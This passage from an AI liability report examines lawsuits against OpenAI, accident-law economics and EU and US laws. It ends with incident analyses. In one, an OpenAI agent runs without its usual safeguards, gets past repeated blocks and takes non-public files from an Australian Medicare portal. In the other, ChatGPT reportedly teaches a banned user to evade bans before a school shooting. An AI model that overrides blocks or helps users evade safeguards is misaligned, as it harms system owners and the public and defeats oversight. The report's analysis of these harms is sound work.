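Sam Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco a year later. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They say the combination of Xanax, kratom and alcohol killed him.

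Sam's parents call GPT-4o a "defective product". Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs. If that is right, it helps the parents with two of the three questions, because OpenAI must have expected people to ask about drugs and had already built a version that could refuse to answer. Whether ChatGPT is a product is still undecided, as it is in *Raine*.

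Sam's parents also claim that OpenAI failed to warn him about lethal combinations and that the chatbot acted as an unlicensed medical adviser, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*. A failure to warn may be easier to prove in this case than in *Raine*. By their account, Sam was asking how to take drugs safely and did not intend to die, so a clear warning that the mixture could kill him might well have stopped him.

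The case involves both misuse and failure, as this report defines them. Sam may have broken OpenAI's rules by asking, but he did not ask for bad advice. OpenAI can still argue that he chose to take the drugs, and a California jury could reduce the damages for that reason.

A student who gets no answer may take the drugs anyway or ask someone who knows less, so a blanket refusal may protect fewer people than a system that explains the danger accurately and declines to help with the rest. The parents would have to show that OpenAI could have built a system that did this reliably.

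### Florida sues over safety claims

Florida's lawsuit concerns the public as a whole. The state's attorney general sued under its consumer protection law and the common law, and wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". On October 14, 2026, eight more states filed suits, which Bernard and Hendrix say rest on similar concerns. These eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

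Whether ChatGPT is a product matters less in a deception claim, because a company can mislead people about a service too. Foreseeability still matters, but mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew when it made its promises. The state may not have to propose a safer design, and it usually doesn't need to trace a particular death to a particular advertisement. Philip Schemel could not show such a link when he sued General Motors over a speeding driver.

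That makes the claim easier to prove, but a company could comply with a ruling against it by describing its chatbot more modestly, without changing the chatbot itself. Courts can order broader remedies, though Florida would then have to defend the changes it wanted.

The states also criticise OpenAI for rating its app as suitable for children from age 12 or 13. The rating is compatible with the rule that under-18s need a parent's consent, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to say it did not expect teenagers to use ChatGPT.

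### When a user hurts someone else

In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University. Several people, including Madison Askins, have since sued OpenAI in federal court. Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. A chatbot cannot face murder charges, so the courts have to decide what OpenAI owed the victims.

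One woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

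The people he attacked never accepted OpenAI's terms of use, and they did nothing that could reduce their damages. In that respect their claims are simpler than the Raines'. Foreseeability is a harder issue because, although OpenAI can expect some of its many users to be violent, as General Motors could expect some drivers to speed, that expectation alone doesn't identify the violent users.

Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and monitoring software catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it would find 99 of the 100 attackers and flag about a million innocent people, roughly 10,000 for each attacker it found. If OpenAI reported everyone flagged to the police, it would invade many people's privacy and make the useful warnings hard to find.

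This supports OpenAI's argument about a duty to warn, but it helps less against a claim that ChatGPT should have refused to assist. A refusal harms an innocent user much less than a visit from the police, so more false alarms are acceptable. Refusing also requires no information beyond the conversation. If the gunman openly asked for help with an attack, ChatGPT could have declined without OpenAI knowing his name or his plans. If each question looked harmless on its own, the plaintiffs will have more trouble describing a safer design that still answers ordinary questions. The courts have not yet decided which description fits the conversations, or whether ChatGPT is a product in these suits.

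Other victims' cases have advanced a little further in court. A former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of her estate claims in a California suit that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", and his own estate is one of the plaintiffs in a separate federal suit. OpenAI failed to stop the federal case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both estates blame the same conversations, but a jury could reduce the damages owed to Soelberg's estate because of what he did, whereas his mother was a bystander.

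In another San Francisco case, a woman says that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and was not a finding that OpenAI had done wrong. Still, it shows that a practical remedy exists once a victim has identified the user to the company, which can then no longer say that it did not know whom to watch.

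### Is OpenAI making the *Evans* argument?

OpenAI calls Adam Raine's conversations an "unintended use", which is close to the "intended purpose" argument that won in *Evans* and lost in *Larsen*, where foreseeable crashes were enough to create a duty. OpenAI knew that some users would discuss suicide, and had written instructions for these conversations as early as 2022. According to the Raines' lawyers, Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He said this after Adam's death, so it doesn't show what OpenAI knew beforehand. The comparison with *Larsen* still works well on foreseeability, and California's rule on misuse also favours the Raines.

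Altman's estimate does not show how many of those people ChatGPT harmed. Some would have died whatever it said, and the figure excludes people who survived, some of whom it may have helped. The comparison with cars begins to fail here, because engineers can crash the same model twice, once with a safer steering column, and measure the difference, but nobody can repeat a boy's last months with a different chatbot. The transcripts record what he and ChatGPT wrote in far more detail than any wreck records a crash, but they can't show what he would have done after a different reply.

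A death also can't be divided the way a crash injury can. Civil courts usually ask whether a safer design would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose 100 similar users died, and a safer chatbot would have saved 40 of them. If nobody can tell which 40, each family can show only a 40% chance that the design mattered. All 100 families may lose, and the company would then pay nothing for the 40 preventable deaths. If the safer chatbot would have saved 60, all 100 may win, and the company would then also pay for the 40 deaths that the safer design wouldn't have prevented.

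Drivers rarely want to crash, but a person who dies by suicide acts intentionally. Courts have often treated the suicide as ending the responsibility of anyone whose earlier conduct contributed to the death. They make exceptions, as Florida's did for a hospital that carelessly treated a man after he had tried to kill himself. But a hospital has taken charge of a particular patient, while OpenAI offers ChatGPT to almost anyone. The Raines would say that OpenAI took on a similar role when it designed a system to keep a suicidal boy talking.

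The Raines also claim more than Erling Larsen did. Larsen's steering shaft made his injuries worse but played no part in causing his crash. The Raines claim that ChatGPT both failed to protect Adam from his crisis and deepened it. If they can prove that, his earlier suicidal thoughts and his decision to end his life do not necessarily excuse OpenAI, because ChatGPT's design would have helped cause the decision that the company blames on him.

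## How should responsibility be split between AI developers and users?

A court decides who must pay for a particular injury after it happens. Economists who study accident law ask which way of dividing such costs would lead people to prevent the most future harm for the least money. Their method is useful when a developer and a user each say that the other should have been more careful, though it doesn't show who deserves blame.

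### The cheapest precaution

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to charge the loss to the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

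The economist Steven Shavell turned this idea into a mathematical model. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) begins with accidents that only one party can prevent. In his example, an accident costs 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if no care is taken, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total expected cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the chance to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

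Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, also covers accidents that both sides can help to prevent. Applied to an AI system, the formula is:

total cost = user care + design care + (probability of harm × size of harm)

In Shavell's model, the probability of harm depends on the care taken by both the injurer and the victim. An AI user can be either. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice is a victim, while a caretaker who types the wrong flat number into an AI system puts someone else in danger.

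The numbers in this version of the heating case are invented. With no precautions, in any given block of flats, the agent has a 1% chance a year of leaving a tenant in the cold with the alarm off, which would cost $50,000. The developer could add a warning, which would take $120 worth of caretakers' time a year to read and act on, or it could stop the agent from touching alarms, which would cost $40 a year per block.

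| Precaution | User care | Design care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 1% | $500 | $500 |
| Warning | $120 | $0 | 0.7% | $350 | $470 |
| Agent cannot touch alarms | $0 | $40 | 0.1% | $50 | $90 |
| Both | $120 | $40 | 0.08% | $40 | $200 |

The design change wins easily. Adding the warning to it would cost $120 to prevent another $10 of harm.

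Now suppose that in older blocks the alarm and the heating share a circuit. Separating them costs $400 a year and leaves $50 of expected harm, for a total of $450. A caretaker who phones the tenant before turning off the heating spends $30 worth of time a year and cuts the chance of harm to 0.2%, which leaves $100 of expected harm. The total is $130, so user care is better in this case.

Making the wrong party pay for harm is expensive in both examples. If the developer had to pay for all the harm in the older blocks, it would spend $400 on new circuits to save $450, and nobody would make the phone calls. If the property company had to pay in the newer blocks, it would spend $120 on reading warnings to save $150. The company could ask the developer for a safer agent instead, but only if it knew about the danger, and the tenant doesn't choose the agent at all. Shavell points out that well-informed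 customers pay less for risky products, which gives the maker a reason to improve them, and that liability becomes useful when customers know too little.

The second example also assumes that caretakers make the calls. If only some do, the average cost rises, and new circuits become cheaper once fewer than about 14% make them. Roughly the same share of Americans in front seats wore seat belts in the early 1980s, so a developer can't count on people to take a precaution just because it takes little effort.

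A court can divide the cost of a harm between the parties. In Shavell's model, making each side pay for falling short of reasonable care leads both to take the right amount of care, provided the court can work out what that amount is. The model also assumes that people can pay for the harm they do. A caretaker who has $2,000 in the bank and would owe $50,000 for causing harm has much less financial reason to be careful than the model assumes. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

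### Five cases

Courts and developers rarely have numbers like these, but they can still ask who controlled what went wrong, who knew of the danger, who could have foreseen this kind of use, and what prevention would have cost each party.

A hospital's chatbot recommends a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes, and a nurse gives it in good faith. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show how technology can move blame onto workers. Once the nurse's job is to check the machine, people blame her for missing its mistake. She had the last chance to stop it, but she may have had two minutes and no way to see where the recommendation came from. The developer could foresee that busy nurses would trust a confident answer, and it could easily check every recommendation against a list of dangerous combinations. The developer should therefore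 bear most of the responsibility, and the hospital some if it gave her no time to check. The nurse would deserve a larger share if she had dismissed a specific warning, unless the system shows a warning with every drug, because nurses would predictably stop reading them.

A man with dementia tells a shopping agent to buy a kettle, forgets, and keeps repeating the order until he has bought forty. His illness leaves him little control over the mistake. The developer may not know about the illness, but it has a record of the orders, and among a million customers it should expect some who are confused. A pause after the third identical order would cost almost nothing and would hardly bother other customers. The developer should bear this loss. *Raine* is harder because experts disagree about which response to a suicidal user is safest, so the case for requiring a safeguard has to account for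 the harm that a badly chosen one might do.

If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords, he deserves the blame and should pay if anyone can find him. Whether the developer should pay too depends on what it could have noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that such an email often looks like any other message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never receives. To refuse all these requests, the chatbot would have to stop writing emails. But if the fraudster asks openly for help with a fraud, or if other people have reported his account and the developer leaves it open, the developer could easily have stopped him and should share the loss. Victims would rather sue the developer if the fraudster has no money, but that isn't enough to make the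 developer responsible, because it doesn't show that the developer could have stopped him.

Suppose a company builds a companionship app on another firm's model and removes the age check and crisis messages because they reduce the time people spend on the app. This deployer should carry most of the responsibility for any resulting harm, because it controlled the safeguards, knew what it was removing, and could have prevented the harm by leaving them in place. Uber similarly switched off Volvo's automatic braking in its test cars. The model's developer shares responsibility if it made a dangerous change easy without explaining the risk, or if it learned what the deployer had done and kept supplying the model.

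The agent that switched off a tenant's alarm acted without being asked. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, written with funding from OpenAI, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) discuss an argument that nobody is responsible in such a case. According to this argument, neither the developer nor the user can control what an autonomous system does, and the system is not the kind of thing that can be responsible. They reply, following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that an AI system acts together with the people who supervise it. Nyholm compares the system to a child who robs a bank with a gun while an adult directs the robbery. The adult is accountable even though the child carries out most of the robbery.

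The bank robbery comparison shows that one person can be responsible for what another does, but the adult wanted the robbery, whereas nobody wanted the alarm turned off. It makes more sense to assign responsibility to whoever gave the agent control of the alarm when it did not need it. If the developer did, it should pay for most of the harm, because the caretaker had no reason to expect that turning off a radiator would silence an alarm. If the property company connected the alarm against the developer's advice, the company should pay for most of the harm.

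Clatterbuck and colleagues note that developers help decide how much users are expected to supervise, which affects how responsibility is shared. A developer can therefore escape responsibility on paper by writing "monitor the agent at all times" in its terms, even if the agent takes 200 actions a minute. An instruction to supervise should shift responsibility to users only if a person can follow it.

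Two disputes over customer service chatbots show why the user's behavior matters. An Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that company policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. The customer had asked an honest question and could not easily have known that the answer was wrong. By contrast, a user manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into offering a car for $1, and the dealer did not have to sell it. Clatterbuck and colleagues think Air Canada could probably have avoided paying by adding a disclaimer that the chatbot might be inaccurate. If so, the disclaimer would have moved the cost to the customer without making the chatbot more accurate.

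### Where cars are a poor guide

People who want to do harm adapt to safeguards, unlike a tree behind a guard rail. If a chatbot refuses to write a fraudster's email, he can describe it as marketing or switch to another system, so the number of refusals overstates the harm prevented. Kroll and colleagues write that safety analysts should generally assume that people who operate a system are acting in good faith. This assumption suits nurses and most drivers but fails for fraudsters, as does much of what engineers learned from car crashes.

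A steering column also has a single purpose, unlike a general chatbot, and engineers could soften it without making the car steer any worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering. Someone who demands such a model, like Philip Schemel, is asking the maker to take a useful ability away from everyone because a few people will abuse it. Many safeguards are much less restrictive. The pause on repeated orders, for example, barely affects other customers.

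Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer of an open-weight model can't see who uses it, switch off an account or force anyone to install an update. According to *AI security policy* (2026), guardrails are modestly effective when the developer runs the model on its own computers, but open models have "unconstrained behavior", so anyone managing the risk has to focus on what happens downstream.

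Makers of open-weight models can be responsible for misuse even though they lose control of a model when they release it. General Motors also lost control of a car when it sold it, and courts still required it to design for crashes it could foresee. Developers likewise have to meet their duty before release. A more important difference between cars and these models is that few people remove a steering column, whereas safeguards are easy to remove from an open-weight model, and the users they were meant to stop often remove them. A developer can therefore do little by adding such safeguards, and its main decision is whether to publish the model at all. Whoever removes the safeguards and offers the resulting model to the public should be responsible for the consequences.

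The developer of a hosted model can change it for every user in a day, whereas for most of the car industry's history, a carmaker that discovered a dangerous part could only write to owners and hope they brought their cars in. The developer can also look for patterns of harm in conversations with the model. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of monitoring much easier than building a model that judges each request correctly, because an investigator can study hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes the attack itself.

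An AI developer that can learn of a danger and remove it the next week has less excuse for leaving it in place than General Motors had in 1963, when Corvairs with the rigid steering shaft had already left the factory. The developer should have a duty to find and fix dangers for as long as it runs the system. On this point, holding developers to the same standard as carmakers would be too lenient, although closer monitoring also means that developers read more private conversations.

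### Whole systems, trained users and outside defences

Several writers reject the idea that most of the work belongs to the developer, for different reasons.

Kroll and colleagues adapted their paper's title from that of Nader's book. The "AUC" in it stands for "area under the curve", a common score for a model's accuracy. They argue that a good score does not make a system safe. Accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. For example, a health programme used a model to find the patients who most needed extra care. The model predicted each patient's medical costs, but American hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers missed this bias even though they had been worried about bias.

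They conclude that "responsibility for accidents vests with the system as a whole". This is a good way to investigate an accident, since it keeps investigators from stopping once they have blamed the nurse. It is less useful for deciding who pays, because a whole system can't pay compensation. And if everyone in it is responsible, each can wait for someone else to act, which is also a weakness of the American Safe System approach. Kroll and colleagues partly answer this objection by praising organisations that spread safety work widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. They also quote an engineer's rule from 1915, when factory owners and machine designers were blaming workers for their injuries. The rule was that if safety depends on something the operator does, the machine should not run until the operator has done it. An AI agent could follow the same rule by refusing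 to shut off any heating until the caretaker has typed the tenant's name.

*Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) gives users more of the responsibility. It compares technical safeguards to seat belts and air bags, and says that "cars only became truly safe when we also insisted that drivers be trained". It argues that AI users should learn to question fluent answers. In one test, the researchers asked an older version of ChatGPT where to find the Atlas Sheep, an animal they had made up. It replied that about 10,000 of them lived in the mountains of Morocco and Algeria.

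The history of car safety does not support what Rosenbacke and colleagues say about training. In 1959 the Bureau of Public Roads found the research on driver education too weak to show that it worked, and the clearest gains from changing drivers' behaviour came later, from laws on seat belts and alcohol. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves also cite Daniel Kahneman's finding that knowing about a bias does little to remove it, and conclude that designers must build in prompts to slow people down. They suggest that a chatbot should write "the model predicts" instead of "I believe", and show its sources or how confident it is, though they admit that such cues have had mixed results and can backfire when poorly designed. By their own reasoning, then, much of the work falls to developers. Training makes more sense for professionals, who use the same system every day and whose employers can require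 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, much as a guard rail works whatever made the car leave the road. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, which they say a model should always refuse to produce. They also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures that don't involve misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that people have to choose case by case. This view fits the five cases better, since the email that looks innocent and the open request for help with a crime need different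 defences.

Outside defences also raise the question of who should pay for them. When General Motors called for safer roads, Nader objected that taxpayers would pay. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise acknowledge that outside defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. They say that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, morally should bear some of the cost of the bad ones. They saw no legal way to make developers do so, but they recommended requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, and cited the principle of the least-cost avoider.

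Their more recent *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, opposes government limits on releasing models. They argue that such limits burden companies that make tools instead of the people who misuse them, and gain only a few months, because public models soon match the best private ones. They would rather strengthen the defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called this kind of resilience the most neglected part of a "broad portfolio of defenses".

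This is a strong argument against relying on release limits, but a weaker one against holding developers liable. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has happened, burdens those who did not cause it, or bypasses the normal processes of government. An ordinary lawsuit over a defective design does none of these things, because it follows an actual injury, burdens only a company whose own choices contributed to it, and goes through the courts. A hospital can improve its defences and still sue the developer of an agent that switched off its alarms.

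### Would liability slow innovation or reward carelessness?

Developers warn that liability will keep useful products off the market. Suppose that, per student each year, a free tutoring chatbot provides $50 of value, earns its developer $5 in advertising, and causes $8 of expected harm that no reasonable design could prevent. Society is better off with the chatbot, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $3 per student and might withdraw it. The developers' warning is therefore a good objection to making them pay for every injury. It is a much weaker objection to making them pay only when they left out a worthwhile precaution, because this developer would then owe nothing.

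One drawback of the narrower rule is that it would let the developer keep offering the chatbot even if it did more harm than good. If the chatbot were worth only $2 to each student, it would bring $7 of benefit, including the advertising income, and $8 of harm, yet the developer could offer it to any number of students as long as its design was reasonable. Shavell identifies this as a general weakness of negligence rules, which control how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do.

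Courts also make mistakes, and a company that fears those mistakes may take too much care, which could lead its chatbot to refuse harmless questions. A woman with chest pains who gets no answer at midnight may wait until morning to see a doctor, and her family would find it hard to sue over advice that nobody gave. Clear standards would reduce this risk. Having no liability also distorts the market, since a developer that spends $40 a block on a safer agent has to compete with one that spends nothing.

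The other worry is that users will stop being careful if someone else always pays. In Shavell's model, this happens when victims get full compensation regardless of what they did, and the usual remedy is to reduce or refuse payment to careless victims. The worry is easy to exaggerate when the user is the one who might get hurt. Few people would take an overdose because their family could sue, and drivers with seat belts did not become much more reckless. The worry is more serious when someone else might get hurt. The caretaker would not have been cold himself, so he or his employer should remain liable for his mistake even if the developer also pays.

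Joint and several liability would best protect the tenant, because she could collect the full amount from the developer even if the caretaker had no money. The developer could then try to recover the caretaker's share from his employer. The developer would sometimes pay more than its own share, but unlike the tenant, it can insure itself and raise its prices.

### How laws and bills divide the burden

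Lawmakers have not agreed on a split. The table covers two European laws, one Californian law and two bills in the US Senate.

| Law or bill | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Makers of defective software pay for injuries without proof of fault |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Developers of high-risk systems must plan for foreseeable misuse |
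| California's AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No defendant can argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Treats AI systems as products and lets injured people sue developers |
| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025 | Protects developers from some claims when professionals use their systems |

The Product Liability Directive comes closest to the *Larsen* rule. It lists software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for Europe whether software counts as one, a question American courts are still debating. Courts judge whether a product is defective partly by its reasonably foreseeable use. The Directive's preamble says that this includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by lost concentration and the behaviour of children. A caretaker's tapping through a screen would probably count as foreseeable misuse.

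The Directive also reflects the difference between cars and hosted software. A maker can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when first sold if the defect came from a later update or from the lack of a safety update the maker could have supplied. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as a manufacturer, which covers the deployer who removes an age check. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is not.

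The Directive's most valuable provision for the tenant in the heating case is that a maker's liability to an injured person does not shrink because a third party, such as the caretaker, also contributed to the harm. Under Florida's rule, she could collect from the developer only its percentage share of the damages. Courts applying the Directive may still reduce the award if the injured person was careless. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, such as money sent to a fraudster.

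The AI Act requires developers and deployers to take precautions before anyone is hurt. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. They must first remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain. That order is consistent with Haddon's approach to car safety. Developers must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign competent people to supervise the system.

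Most of these high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, by up to 16 months for systems like the one that screens applicants. The Act doesn't itself entitle an injured person to damages, but it can help with a claim. Under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered.

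On foreseeable misuse, the European rules are better than Colorado's new law, which rewards a developer for writing a narrow list of intended uses.

AB 316 rules out only one defense, that the AI acted on its own. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, so neither the developer nor the property company could use that defense against the tenant in the heating case. Both could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they did not cause it, or that someone else was at fault. The law leaves a jury to divide the blame between the companies and the caretaker.

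The two Senate bills take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers in federal court over unreasonable designs and missing warnings. A deployer would be liable in the same way if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to make customers give up these rights.

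The RISE Act, proposed by the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its system to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, documents describing how the system works and where it fails. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The professional would remain responsible to the client.

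The case for this exchange is reasonable. A doctor knows the patient, has training and insurance, and can reject a bad suggestion. The published documents would also help everyone who uses the system. But the bill assumes that the professional can always prevent errors at lower cost than the developer. A doctor who reads that a system gets 3% of doses wrong doesn't know which 3%, and checking every dose by hand could take longer than working without the system. If the developer could catch most of those errors with a simple automatic check, disclosing the error rate should not excuse it from paying. The protection would be easier to justify if it covered only mistakes that a careful professional could realistically catch. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

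## Does a three-phase analysis help explain AI incidents?

William Haddon designed his matrix for injuries that happen suddenly and in one place. Injury researchers have since proposed using it for highly automated vehicles, together with a model that treats safety as several imperfect layers. The matrix has no established version for chatbots or AI agents, so the two AI matrices below are this report's own. One covers a failure, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the other a misuse, in which a ChatGPT user attacked a Canadian school.

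### When does an AI event begin?

A car crash is over almost at once, but an AI system's harmful output can come months before the harm it causes. For AI, *event* here means the whole period from the system's first harmful output or action until the harm is done. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word more narrowly in *Understanding AI Harms*, for the actual harm. The broader definition is better for finding remedies because it includes the time when people can still intervene.

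Three-phase analysis is harder to apply to AI incidents than to car crashes because it can be unclear when an AI incident begins and ends. A crash begins when the car hits something, but a chatbot's hundredth reply may be dangerous only because of the 99 before it. A crash ends when its energy is spent, whereas someone who copies a private file can misuse it years later.

Sometimes no harm follows. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, also accepts "near harm", according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). An early entry describes Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. In a case like that, the event phase has to end when the danger passes.

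### An agent breaks into a Medicare portal

In the early hours of June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

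The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page records that the OpenAI agent got past repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent took public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor.

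The response took far longer than the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw in the website | 88 |
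| About September 19 | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and set up an Australian task force.

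In the matrix below, each cell gives a fact or a likely weakness, then something that somebody could have done about it.

| Phase | People running the agent | AI agent | Website | Organisations and laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | They let it reach live government sites; they could have limited it to an approved list | It lacked the usual safeguards; OpenAI could have kept them on | Outsiders could run instructions on the server through a public page; testing might have found this flaw | Australia had no offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model; one might have made OpenAI more careful |
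| Event | Nobody stopped the run; OpenAI could have required a person's approval for any way round a block | It carried on after repeated blocks; it could have halted at the first | The server let it read internal files; tighter permissions would have kept it to public ones | The agency learned of the breach only by email; an automatic alert could have reached its security staff, who work round the clock |
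| Post-event | They knew by August 12; they could have told the agency that day | The model may still behave this way; OpenAI could retrain it and test it on a copy of the site | The flaw was still there in September; earlier notice would have let the agency close it | The email went to a public inbox; an emergency contact would have been quicker |

The bottom row is the most useful because it shows that the flaw stayed open for almost three months. Anyone else who found it in that time could have used it with worse intentions. Discussions of a rogue agent tend to focus on why it broke in and can miss this.

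Separating detection from notice also shows how much a reporting law could achieve. If a law had required OpenAI to tell the victim within three days of discovering a breach, and OpenAI discovered this one on August 12, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. To shorten the rest of the delay, OpenAI would have needed to notice blocked attempts as they happened.

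### A banned user attacks a school

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had first flagged her ChatGPT conversations in June 2025 but did not alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

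The company also appears to have banned her. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that ChatGPT gave her tips for avoiding "another account ban". Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) reports a journalist's finding that the chatbot taught her to get around its safeguards.

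*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September for failing to notify the authorities. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police, and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It bases this allegation on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal.

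The matrix below assumes that the conversations in June 2025 were already part of the planning, which would mean the event lasted about eight months. Less is publicly known about this case, so the cells list only possible measures, some of which might have made no difference.

| Phase | Attacker and victims | ChatGPT | Home and school | OpenAI, police and the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Relatives or doctors get help for a troubled teenager | OpenAI trains the model to refuse help with violence | Owners lock guns away | Lawmakers set out when a company must warn the police |
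| Event | Someone trained to do so talks to her after the first flag | The model refuses to help her plan or avoid a ban | Locked doors slow an attacker down | OpenAI alerts the police and looks for new accounts after the ban |
| Post-event | Survivors get medical care and counselling | OpenAI finds the replies that helped her and changes the model | The province replaces the school | Independent investigators see the chats and publish what they learn |

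Anyone who thinks the event began with the first shot would move OpenAI's warning and its search for new accounts up a row, but the measures themselves would be the same. Using the longer event makes it easier to see that banning the account did not end the danger, since she could still carry out an attack without it and apparently came back to ChatGPT.

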